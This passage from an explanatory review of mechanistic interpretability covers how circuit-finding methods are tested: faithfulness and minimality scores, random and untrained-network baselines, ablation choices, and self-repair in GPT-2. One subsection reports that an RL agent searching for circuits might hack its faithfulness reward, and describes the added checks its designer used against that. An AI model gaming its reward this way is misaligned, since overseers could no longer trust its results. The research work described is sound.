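Yet the researchers call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability". To check whether they could understand the circuits, they spent about a day on each of three tasks, removing leftover nodes by hand and testing their descriptions of the rest. Their account of how a model counts nested brackets let them predict an error that circuit size alone would not have revealed. The model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close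 a nested list with too few brackets. The full model did make this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, so the researchers don't expect to build or fully explain leading models with this method. They also regard mean ablation as an imperfect test and think that full confidence in the circuits would require some form of causal scrubbing.

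### A faithful circuit as possible reward hacking

In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained a reinforcement learning agent to find circuits in GPT-2 small. Such an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a reward, and may earn it in ways its designer didn't intend (reward hacking). Khadka therefore required further evidence before trusting a high faithfulness score, since the score could itself be an artefact.

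The agent starts with the 3,000 edges that attribution patching ranks highest, and removes some of them at each step. It earns the increase in

w(1 − k/K) − λ × max(0, τ − f)

where k is the number of edges left, K is 3,000, f is faithfulness, and τ is the target. The first term rewards removing edges and the second penalises missing the target. Keeping all 3,000 edges makes both terms zero, so an agent that removes nothing earns nothing. If w were zero, no circuit could do better than that. The formula also gives no credit for faithfulness above the target, so a larger circuit can't justify its size with a slightly higher score.

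Khadka then checked whether the circuit contained the components that earlier researchers had found by hand, whether ablating it destroyed the behaviour, and whether a random circuit of the same size was unfaithful. The whole model passes the first two checks but fails the third, because the only circuit of its size is the model itself, which is perfectly faithful.

The agent's circuits did well on seven behaviours it had not seen in training. Faithfulness was between −0.05 and 0.04 after the circuits were ablated, and random circuits of the same size had a faithfulness of 0.00. For the six behaviours with known components, the circuits contained nearly all of those components, including 11 of 12 for subject–verb agreement.

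The same experiments show that circuits can pass these checks with many unnecessary edges. The agent's first circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" passed all three with 628 edges and a faithfulness of 0.997, but Khadka found that ACDC needed only 67 edges to reach 0.94. Some of the larger circuit's extra edges did therefore contribute. For a simple logic puzzle, a circuit of 1,175 edges also passed, with a faithfulness of 0.83. After some further training on that puzzle, the agent found a circuit with 290 edges and a faithfulness of 0.92. Khadka acknowledges that ACDC found smaller circuits on nine of the ten behaviours compared. On the tenth, ACDC never reached the required faithfulness of 0.9.

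The checks allow padding because extra edges can only help a circuit include known components, and removing the padded circuit usually still destroys the behaviour. The random comparison catches padding only when a circuit is so large that almost any selection of that many edges would work. A circuit with 628 of 32,000 edges is far smaller than that.

### Circuits that correct the model's mistakes

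A search can also return a circuit that is more accurate than the model it is meant to explain. If the model chooses the wrong name and the circuit chooses the right one, the circuit has left out whatever caused the mistake. This barely affects average scores when mistakes are rare. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-2 small made only 225 mistakes on one set of 26,000 sentences for the indirect object task, so a circuit could choose the right name in all 225 cases and still agree with the model more than 99% of the time.

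They therefore measured agreement separately on the sentences that the model got right and those it got wrong. These are their results with mean ablation:

| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 26 heads | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| Attribution patching | 6,498 edges | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
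| Edge pruning | about 260 edges | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The task has only two possible answers, so when the model is wrong and a circuit gives a different name, that name is correct. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand corrected about 85% of GPT-2 small's mistakes. The circuits found by the three automated searches also corrected most of them, even though the searches were meant to match the model's full output distribution, not the right answer.

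The gap may arise because mistakes are close calls, which any small disturbance could reverse. Zhang and colleagues compared mistakes with correct answers that were equally close. This removed most of the gap on some multiple-choice science questions, but a gap remained for every circuit on the indirect object task. Giving mistakes half of the total weight in ACDC's search raised agreement on them from 9.3% to 37.0% but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

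Adding parts to the hand-found circuit worked better. Zhang and colleagues searched for attention heads, each at a particular position in the sentence, that would help the circuit reproduce the model's mistakes, with a penalty for each addition. With 63 additions, agreement on mistakes in new sentences rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point. Similar random additions did less well. The search therefore recovered parts of the mechanism that a strict size limit, or a test based on average performance, would have excluded as unnecessary.

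The whole model reproduces all of its own mistakes, so this test favours large circuits and needs to be paired with a penalty for size. A circuit can also score well on it for the wrong reasons. In an experiment with ACDC circuits, Zhang and colleagues ablated with values taken from sentences that the model got wrong, and this reproduced more of the mistakes. But raising the score of the repeated name by a fixed amount reproduced at least as many, without restoring any of the computation that had caused them.

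## Statistical tests against random, padded and untrained baselines

Minimality and faithfulness scores are hard to judge without a baseline, which statistical tests supply. Researchers have compared proposed circuits with random circuits, padded versions of the proposed circuits, and what the same method finds in an untrained network.

### Five null hypotheses

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, by Claudia Shi and colleagues, proposes five tests. Each has a null hypothesis, a default claim that researchers reject only when the data would be very unlikely if the claim were true. M is again the full model, and C is the circuit, here a set of edges. s(C) is the circuit's task score on a given input, such as the logit difference. The gap g(C) is the average distance between the circuit's scores and the model's, so a lower gap means a more faithful circuit.

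The null hypothesis of the equivalence test is that the circuit and the model are about equally likely to outscore each other:

|P(s(C) > s(M)) − 1/2| < ε

In the experiments, ε was 0.1, so the circuit should win on 40% to 60% of inputs. Because the test only counts wins, a circuit that scores far too high on half the inputs and far too low on the other half would pass.

For independence, the null hypothesis is that after the circuit is gone, the remaining model's score carries no information about the full model's score:

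s(M \ C) ⊥ s(M)

The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of". The researchers test for independence by measuring how strongly the two scores depend on each other, then shuffling one set of scores among the inputs many times and measuring again. The circuit fails if the dependence is clearly stronger in the real pairing than in the shuffled ones.

The null hypothesis of the minimality test is that a given edge matters more than most useless edges. In all three tests, the null hypothesis describes an ideal circuit, so a circuit passes unless the data provide enough evidence against it, which makes passing easier with less data. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real failure.

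The other two tests put the burden of proof on the circuit, which has to beat random circuits R. For sufficiency, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is more faithful than R less than a fraction q of the time:

P(g(C) < g(R)) < q

For partial necessity, it is that removing the circuit does more damage than removing R at most a fraction q of the time:

P(g(M \ C) > g(M \ R)) ≤ q

The researchers set q to 0.9 and drew 100 random circuits for each comparison. They built each circuit by adding random paths from input to output until it had enough edges.

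Taken literally, the equivalence test rejects the whole model as not equivalent to itself. The model always ties with itself and never wins, so the probability in the formula is 0, as far from 1/2 as possible. The same problem arises for any circuit that matches the model exactly, and Shi and colleagues note that the test can't be applied in such cases.

### Inflated circuits

The minimality test of Shi and colleagues uses edges that are probably useless to estimate how large an edge's effect should be:

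1. Remove an edge e from the circuit C and measure δ(e, C), the average absolute change in the score.
2. Add a random path from input to output to the original circuit, with at least one new edge. The result is an inflated circuit, C′.
3. Pick one of the new edges, e′, at random. Remove it from C′ and measure the change in the same way.
4. Repeat the last two steps with many random paths. The experiments used 1,000 or 10,000 samples.
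5. Compare the effect of e with the effects of the added edges.

The null hypothesis is

P(δ(e, C) > δ(e′, C′)) > q

With q = 0.9, an edge counts as unnecessary if the data show that its effect is not larger than that of 90% of the added edges. A circuit fails if it has any unnecessary edges. Because a circuit with more edges is more likely to fail by chance, the researchers divide the 5% significance level by the number of edges they test.

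The method assumes that the added paths are useless. Researchers can't check this directly, because if they knew which edges were useless, they wouldn't need the test. The made-up network from the first section shows how the assumption can fail. Its parts A to E contribute 2.5, 1.0, 0.2, −0.1 and 0 to the score. Suppose each part is its own path, and a random addition is equally likely to be any part outside the circuit.

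| Proposed circuit | Effects of the parts available to add | Result |
|---|---|---|
| B | 2.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | B looks unnecessary |
| A, B | 0.2, 0.1, 0 | Minimal |
| A, B, E | 0.2, 0.1 | E is unnecessary |
| A, B, C, D | 0 | Minimal |
| A, B, C, D, E | None | No test possible |

The test works as intended for A and B, and it flags E. But when the circuit contains only B, one in four additions is A, which matters more than B, so B beats only 75% of the additions and looks unnecessary. Leaving an important part out of the circuit can make a useful part fail the test.

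Dense padding has the opposite effect, because adding weak parts to a circuit removes them from the comparison and lowers the standard for everything else. Once C and D are in the circuit, only E remains for comparison, and any effect above zero is enough to pass. If the circuit is the whole model, there is no new edge to add, so the test can't be run.

The test removes only one edge at a time, so it also rejects a circuit made of two identical chains and can pass two parts that cancel each other out.

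### Results on six circuits

Shi and colleagues tested six circuits. Two are synthetic circuits in transformers compiled from known programs, and the other four were found by earlier researchers in trained transformers. Of these four, the indirect object and greater-than circuits are from GPT-2 small, and the induction and docstring circuits are from much smaller models. The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.

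| Circuit | Share of inputs on which it outscored the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | Always tied | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | 10% | Fail | Fail | Pass (disputed) |
| Indirect object | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

(The original table's caption defines a tick as a rejected null hypothesis, but that would make the synthetic circuits fail. The text treats ticks as agreement with the ideal, and so does the table above.)

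The docstring result is in doubt because the paper contradicts itself. In the main text, the circuit passes the minimality test, but in an appendix it fails, with fewer than half of its edges distinguishable from the added ones. Even in the main text, the researchers concede that some of the circuit's edges can be removed without loss. They explain that the added edges had effects close to zero, which made the test very easy to pass.

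They then removed edges from the two GPT-2 circuits in order, starting with those that had mattered least. About 50% of the greater-than circuit's edges could be removed with no loss of faithfulness, and about 20% of the indirect object circuit's edges with little loss. Both circuits had become standard benchmarks for automated searches, so a search that correctly left out the useless edges would have scored lower.

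All four circuits were still far better than random ones. The indirect object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, and the other two beat random circuits with 30%. The 90% figure is less surprising than it sounds, because if a behaviour needs 50 particular edges and a random circuit includes each with a probability of 90%, it will include all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. Shi and colleagues therefore also estimated how often a random circuit contains the whole proposed circuit. If the proposed circuit is the mechanism, random circuits should match its faithfulness about that often. The induction circuit came closer to this pattern than the docstring circuit did.

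### When removing everything does less damage

All four circuits did better on partial necessity than random circuits drawn from their complements. When the comparison was with random circuits drawn from the entire model, which may include some of the tested circuit's edges, the docstring circuit failed and the other three passed.

The researchers then made the random circuits larger, expecting that at some size knocking them out would do more damage than knocking out the proposed circuit. This never happened for the indirect object and greater-than tasks, where even knocking out the whole model did less damage than knocking out the proposed circuit.

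This happened with resample ablation, which replaces the model's signals with those from a similar prompt. Knocking out every edge this way amounts to running the model on the other prompt. Knocking out only the circuit mixes signals from the two prompts, which can push the score further from its normal value. For instance, suppose the circuit adds 4 to the score and everything else subtracts 0.5, so the model's score is 3.5. Removing everything brings the score to 0, a change of 3.5, but removing only the circuit brings it to −0.5, a change of 4.

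The pattern disappeared under zero ablation. Shi and colleagues concluded that knock-out damage alone isn't enough to judge a circuit. Knock-out damage is also a poor safeguard against padding, since more damage doesn't always mean more of the mechanism was removed.

### Rivals of the same size

Comparing a circuit with random circuits of equal size has since become a built-in option in research software. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, present CircuitKIT, a library that finds circuits and runs six kinds of checks on them. One check compares the circuit with random circuits of the same size and with an equally large selection of the parts with the largest weights. It reports the ratio of the scores and

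z = (circuit's score − average random score) / standard deviation of the random scores

Seth and colleagues ran the comparison with random circuits on six language models and two tasks, and the proposed circuit scored higher in all 12 cases. In five cases, it scored 1.2 to 7.2 times as high. In the other seven, the random circuits scored zero or less, so the ratio was undefined.

These circuits can be very large. For the indirect object task in Llama-3.2-1B, the circuit kept 371 of the model's 528 nodes, so a random circuit of that size would share about 261 of them on average. The proposed circuit still scored 7.2 times as high as a random one, so leaving out 157 random nodes was much more harmful than leaving out the 157 that the search rejected. This is good evidence that the rejected nodes matter less, but it doesn't show that the model needs the other 371.

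A heavily padded circuit can win this kind of comparison easily. Suppose that only 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads contribute to some task, and that removing any of them lowers faithfulness. A circuit with those 26 heads and 98 idle ones would beat about 99% of random circuits of the same size, because nearly all of those would lack at least one of the 26.

An explanation that includes all 144 heads can't be usefully compared with random sets of the same size, because the only such set is the whole model, as in Khadka's random check. The ratio is 1, and z is undefined because it is zero divided by zero. The whole model fails the sufficiency test because it can't be more faithful than itself, but this failure isn't evidence against it as an explanation. The correct explanation of the three-gate system from the first section includes every gate and would fail in the same way. Using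 smaller sets doesn't help, because the whole model is perfectly faithful and outperforms any set that isn't.

A fair comparison also depends on counting all the edges that the test leaves intact. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* points out that most studies keep every outgoing edge of each part in the circuit, even if the search selected only one of them. In its experiments, this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over a test that kept only the selected edges. The extra edges are padding not counted in the circuit's reported size, so a random circuit matched to that size would be at an unfair disadvantage if the test kept only its listed edges.

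A circuit can outscore the alternatives without working by itself. Seth and colleagues found a circuit for refusing harmful requests in a small Qwen model that scored 1.71 times as high as random circuits and 1.44 times as high as the circuit selected by weight. But when they set everything outside it to zero, the model leaned towards complying.

### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

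*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Maxime Méloux and colleagues, argues that AI interpretability has a similar problem. The paper collects cases in which a method found a plausible explanation of a network with random weights:

- Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly determined the output, can look convincing after researchers randomise the weights.
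- Probes can read information out of random networks with high accuracy.
- Sparse autoencoders find seemingly meaningful features in untrained transformers.
- Circuit searches and causal abstraction can also produce explanations of random networks, as Sutter and colleagues found with their flexible mappings.

Correcting for the number of tests isn't enough, because a probe can do much better than guessing even on a random network. The network still passes on information about its input, and the probe can learn to use it. For example, if the word "terrible" always produces the same random pattern, a probe can learn that this pattern usually means a bad film review, although the network has learned nothing about reviews.

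The proposed remedy is to run the same method on many randomised copies of the network. If there are B copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

Méloux and colleagues compared probes on BERT, a language model from Google, with probes on 20 copies with random weights. Probes for whether a film review was positive did better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on the random copies. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better only at the middle layers. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a layer can reach the 5% level only by beating every copy. Dividing the 5% threshold by 12 to correct for testing BERT's 12 layers would require at least 239 copies.

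The choice of random network also matters. In a third experiment, on the locations of places around the world, the researchers randomised the layers of a Pythia model but kept its trained word embeddings. Those embeddings already held some geographical information, and the trained model's final layers did better than the randomised ones. Because both networks had the same embeddings, this comparison isolates what the trained layers add, which a comparison with a fully random network can't do.

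Unlike a comparison by size, this test can detect the whole-model explanation. Suppose a method always returns the entire network and is scored by how closely the circuit's output matches the network's. The match is perfect in the trained network and in all B copies, so p = (1 + B)/(B + 1) = 1, the worst possible result.

But the result depends on the score. If the score is the circuit's logit difference, the whole trained model gets 3.56 on indirect object identification and a random copy gets about zero. Treating the whole model as the circuit then gives the lowest possible p-value, only because the trained model can do the task and the copies can't. With either score, a search that finds a small faithful circuit in the trained network and nothing comparable in the random ones can still pass if the circuit it returns also includes a few dozen idle components.

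An older check requires the explanation itself to change when the model's weights change. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two versions for methods that score the parts of an input. One randomises the model's weights, and the other trains the model on shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation and deconvolution, two well-known ways of highlighting image pixels, failed the first version. The explanation "every part matters" would fail both, since it stays the same whatever the weights are. According to the paper, passing these checks is necessary but not sufficient.

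*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (ICML 2026) also calls the comparison with random networks a low bar. More broadly, it proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty and explicit alternatives. Two different circuits that explain the same behaviour equally well may both beat every random network, in which case the test gives no reason to prefer either.

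### What auditors can ask for

None of these tests is required. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in the field, finds no consensus on how to assess whether an interpretation is complete or minimal. It suggests that statisticians develop methods for testing thousands of neurons at once.

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) propose that researchers develop shared guidelines and revise them as evidence accumulates. Their example guidelines include running each method on random models and checking that its results get worse. They say an explanation that survives randomised weights or labels "fails a minimum bar". They also count it as a warning sign if changes outside the circuit affect the behaviour about as much as changes inside it.

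One proposed checklist for claims to have found a minimal circuit has ten items, including sufficiency, necessity, small size, comparison with null baselines and stability across random seeds. A language model checks whether the written explanation gives evidence for each item. In a trial on a toy account of the indirect object circuit, eight items passed. The other two failed because the account included no evidence from multiple seeds and no analysis of what happens when a search has to choose between equally good edges.

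The whole-model explanation should fail this checklist on size, and on null baselines if the score measures agreement with the network. A moderately padded circuit could pass, because no item requires comparing each part with parts known or presumed to be useless. The paper's formula for minimality requires only that removing any part makes the circuit even slightly less faithful, and its sample guideline lets researchers set the tolerance in advance. Lan and colleagues say that guidelines shouldn't serve as definitive checklists of correctness. The tool also checks only what researchers have written, so an auditor would still have to rerun the experiments to verify the evidence.

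## Experiments on how the choice of ablation creates or hides necessity

Whether ablating a part does damage depends on what replaces its signal and on how the rest of the network responds. The replacement may disrupt the network in a way unrelated to the part's role, which makes an unnecessary part look necessary (false necessity) and lets it pass a minimality test. Other parts may also make up for the loss, so that a part the network normally uses looks unnecessary (missed necessity) and researchers leave it out of their account of the mechanism.

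### Replacement values that do too much or too little

Miller and colleagues describe a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection runs from the input to an attention head, and the program uses it only to tell the head the position of each token. Positions don't depend on which characters the text contains, so resample ablation replaces this signal with an equivalent one and the output stays the same. Zero ablation destroys the signal and makes the output wrong, so the connection counts as necessary only under this second method.

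The choice of ablation had already caused confusion in one comparison of search methods. Conmy and colleagues defined the correct circuit as the connections needed under zero ablation but searched for it with resampling, and all three of their methods seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used resampling both to define the circuit and to search for it, and adapted all three methods to work on connections, each method recovered the circuit perfectly.

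Either answer can be right, depending on how the task is defined. If the task includes working out positions, the connection belongs in the circuit. Similarly, in the indirect object task, zero ablation also tests the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, while mean ablation holds that behavior fixed and tests only the choice between names.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all replacement values on one scale. They used pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ in a single fact. If a neuron's value is a on one statement and a′ on its partner, with midpoint m and difference Δ = a′ − a, then replacing the value with v amounts to a dose of

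λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its value from the opposite statement. Suppose a neuron is at 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. The midpoint is 4 and Δ is −4, so zero ablation is a dose of −2, which goes well past the value for the false statement and would exaggerate the neuron's importance. If the neuron's average over the dataset is 5, mean ablation is a dose of 0.5, which leaves half the signal in place and would understate the neuron's importance.

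### Parts joined by AND or OR

Even with a well-chosen replacement value, the result depends on whether the experiment starts from a normal run of the network or a corrupted one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two procedures. Researchers can damage a normal run by inserting a part's signal from a corrupted sentence, such as one with different names. Or they can start with a run on the corrupted sentence and repair it by restoring the part's normal signal.

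Suppose a third part, C, receives signals from A and B and passes the result to the output. In an AND arrangement, C works only if both signals are normal, while in an OR arrangement one normal signal is enough.

| Signal from A | Signal from B | Does C work under AND? | Does C work under OR? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Yes | Yes |
| Corrupted | Normal | No | Yes |
| Normal | Corrupted | No | Yes |
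| Corrupted | Corrupted | No | No |

A damage experiment starts from the normal run in the top row and corrupts one signal. Under AND, C fails whichever signal is corrupted, so the experiment finds both A and B. Under OR, C keeps working, so A and B both appear to do nothing. A repair experiment starts from the bottom row and restores one signal. Under OR, restoring either signal makes C work, so the experiment finds both A and B, but under AND, restoring only one changes nothing.

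Repairing can also make an explanation look too small. In another example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a network completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination. Restoring only the neuron's normal value brings back the answer, because that value already reflects the head's output. Restoring only the head does nothing, because the word "Peace" is still missing. A researcher who relied on repairs would therefore report a circuit containing only the neuron.

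The whole model passes both kinds of test, as it passed the earlier tests of sufficiency and collective necessity.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) combined the two procedures. They classed a connection as AND if only damaging reveals it, as OR if only repairing reveals it, and as an "adder", whose effects add up, if both do. In GPT-2 small, the classes behaved roughly as expected. Removing one AND connection did about as much harm as removing two, while removing one OR connection did little. On the indirect object task, almost all the OR connections into a part came from heads with the same function, as one would expect of backups.

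When the circuits had equal numbers of connections, removing the combined circuits did more damage than removing those found by damaging alone, though both kinds were about equally faithful. The combined circuits also varied less between runs. But the classification depends on how many connections each procedure may select. If damaging selects far more than repairing, some adders are classified as AND. Chen and colleagues assume that equal numbers are best.

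### Self-repair

OR arrangements are the simplest model of missed necessity, and Wang and colleagues' backup name movers were the first well-documented case in a language model. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The team ablated the model's attention layers one at a time on 1,209 factual prompts and measured how much each later layer then added to the score of the model's preferred answer. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. Some attention layers contributed more, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's score, lowered it less. The model compensated even though DeepMind had trained it without dropout, a technique that randomly disables units during training and had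 seemed a possible cause of such backups.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single heads and from factual prompts to ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct word's score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, they count the missing 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair in several model families. It was incomplete and varied widely from word to word, sometimes exceeding the head's original contribution.

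Possibly 30% of it needed no backup part at all. Before producing its output, a transformer divides its running list of numbers by a measure of their overall size, S. Ablating a helpful head usually shrinks this to S′, which magnifies everything else:

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score − (S/S′) × head's contribution

This version assumes that the head contributes nothing once it is ablated. If the original score is 15, the head originally contributes 0.3 and S/S′ is 1.02, the score changes by only 0.300 − 0.306 = −0.006. The head then appears to have almost no effect, even though no other component has compensated for its removal. Zero ablation can even shrink S so much that removing a helpful head raises the correct word's score.

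*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) looks for backups by measuring each part's ablation effect first with a chosen set of main parts intact, then with that set removed. It ranks parts by how much the effect grows. In the earlier model with two chains, choosing the first chain as the main parts would reveal b1 and b2 but not the idle part e. The method resembles Wang and colleagues' minimality criterion with the set K fixed in advance, so nobody can search for a K that makes a useless part look important.

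In GPT-2 small, removing the three main name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.28, from 2.57. Removing the eight known backups as well lowered it 1.9 times as much as expected from the separate effects. Gong and colleagues' ranking placed a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing and not just on how badly the model is disrupted. The ranking still mixes other heads in with the backups. Among the heads ranked down to and including each known backup, on average only 56% are known backups. To use the method, the analyst also has to know the main components already.

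Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that backups switch on at all. They argue that the parts that seem to take over were already opposing the ablated part in normal runs. In their account, a later part's contribution to the correct verdict is

E(λ) = own + γλ

where λ is the dose given to the earlier part, "own" is what the later part contributes without it, and γ is a fixed slope. Suppose "own" is 0 and γ is −0.5. The later part lowers the score by 0.5 in a normal run, does nothing at a dose of 0, and raises the score by 0.5 at a dose of −1. An experimenter who compared only the first and last of these would think that a backup had switched on.

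They tested this on true and false statements in four language models. Of 81 later neurons and other directions in the networks' activity, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those worked against the earlier part. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ fairly well. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the formula, and all seven worked against the earlier part.

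This is good evidence against a sudden switch in those parts, but it does not establish that self-repair has a single explanation. The formula holds only for doses between −1 and 1, and the researchers chose to test directions that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. Rushing and Nanda saw most of their noise on ordinary text, which is much more varied.

Parts of a model often seem to oppose each other in normal runs. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that layers in five of seven model families tend to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. Doubling a layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly, and removing the contribution could make the next layer supply some of it. They did not find this pattern in GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup name movers there.

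If Ahmad and colleagues are right about those heads, the case for including them in the circuit is stronger. A head that lowers the score in every run is part of the network's normal mechanism, whereas a backup that acts only after a failure is arguably irrelevant to it.

### Many scores for one circuit

These effects also make faithfulness scores unstable. Miller and colleagues traced how the 87% score of the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small moves with details of the test:

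- Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised it substantially.
- Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation.
- Ablating at every token position, and not just those outside the circuit, lowered it.
- Computing the mean from more sentences raised it.

The version that best matched Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, with specific connections at specific positions, had a median score well over 100%.

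A circuit's score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 on the first and 0.4 on the second. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 83%. Computing a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 400%, which average 238%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and the second gave their circuit a much higher score. The percentages for single sentences also varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

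### Equal-sized circuits in the wrong order

An unstable score might still rank circuits correctly. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing circuits of the same size, so that neither could score higher by including more of the network. Four of the 14 tasks (indirect objects, greater-than, docstrings and acronyms) had circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand. The other ten came from InterpBench, a set of small, partly artificial transformers with known mechanisms.

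Each circuit received two scores. Faithfulness, F, was how close the circuit's output probabilities were to the full model's on 100 prompts, measured by KL divergence. The behavioural score, Q, was how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 100 other prompts. For greater-than, Q counted valid answers instead. A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with the lower Q has the higher F. F used each of resampling, mean ablation and zero ablation in turn, while Q always used resampling.

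The first experiment used no search algorithm. Geng and colleagues took each known circuit, replaced anywhere from one part to 75% of the circuit with parts from outside it, and compared the altered circuits with one another. Under resampling, F misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs on the four language-model tasks. On greater-than, the rate rose from 4.4% under resampling to 53.4% under zero ablation, which is worse than chance. In those misranked pairs, the circuit with the higher F had a Q about 26 percentage points lower on average. But zero ablation isn't always the worst choice. When they compared the hand-found indirect object circuit with its altered versions, F misranked 33.9% of pairs under mean ablation and only 3.9% under zero ablation.

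Ablation can score a known true circuit below an altered version of it. On one InterpBench task, zero ablation misranked 72% of these comparisons, with an average gap in Q of 61 points.

The second experiment used circuits from four automated searches, each run 30 times per task. These are the misranking rates for the four language-model tasks:

| Search method | F with resampling | F with mean ablation | F with zero ablation |
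|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| Attribution patching with averaged gradients | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Learned masks | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

Replacing KL divergence with the logit difference or a difference in probabilities gave similar rates under resampling.

The misrankings in the resampling column are less serious than they look, because the average gap in Q among those pairs was between 0.9 and 2 points. Geng and colleagues tested each prompt with three sets of replacement signals, so on a task with one answer per prompt, a point is three answers out of 300. Some of these reversals may be sampling noise between circuits of nearly equal quality. The gaps under zero ablation are larger, so noise is a less likely explanation for them.

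But Q also depends on resampling. A lower Q means that a circuit is worse at reproducing the model's answers when surrounded by resampled signals, which doesn't prove that it is further from the real mechanism. The 53.4% figure therefore shows that zero ablation and resampling rank circuits differently, and only other evidence can favour resampling. Some evidence does, because the known InterpBench circuits had a Q of at least 97%, and Q generally fell as more of their parts were swapped out. However, the hand-found docstring circuit had a Q of only 34%, and several searches found circuits that did better. Geng and colleagues accept that they have shown errors in ranking behaviour, not in identifying mechanisms.

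They attribute the errors to what they call context distortion. The parts inside a circuit still run normally during the test, but they receive replaced signals from outside it, and a circuit may score well because it happens to work with those signals. To test this, they chose 100 pairs that F had misranked on both sets of prompts and whose Q differed by at least half a point. They then restored the full model's normal signals on some of the connections outside the circuits and recomputed F. For 96 of the pairs, they found a set of connections that, when restored, made F rank the pair correctly on both sets of prompts. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections they could choose from was enough.

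F had used resampling in 50 cases, and 49 of these were among the successes. Resampled signals are real, but they come from another sentence and may not suit the one the circuit is processing.

The experiment supports context distortion as a cause, but 96% probably overstates its share, because the researchers allowed up to 50 attempts per case and restored signals can carry information that the circuit couldn't compute alone. A useful control would check how often similar restorations put correctly ranked pairs in the wrong order.

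### Size limits and the right small circuit

A cap on size excludes the whole-model explanation, which context distortion cannot affect because the whole model has no outside signals to replace. A heavily padded circuit has few such signals, so distortion can give larger circuits a further advantage in faithfulness.

The cap doesn't determine which small circuit is right. In an example from Chen and colleagues, A1 and A2 feed an AND gate, A3 and A4 feed an OR gate, and the output is the sum of the two results. The smallest faithful circuit needs both A1 and A2 but only one of A3 and A4, so two circuits are equally small. The smallest set whose removal destroys the behaviour needs both A3 and A4 but only one of A1 and A2. All four parts belong to the mechanism, but either search omits one of them.

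Anyone claiming that a circuit is minimal should therefore state which replacement values they used and whether they damaged a clean run or repaired a damaged one. A part that matters under only one kind of ablation needs a further check before anyone calls it padding or part of the mechanism. If it matters only under zero ablation, it may supply a constant that the network relies on, like the position signal in the compiled transformer. If it matters only when repairing a damaged run, it may be one of several parts that can do the same job, and ablating the others first would test that.

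## Experiments on whether a circuit is specific to its task and unique

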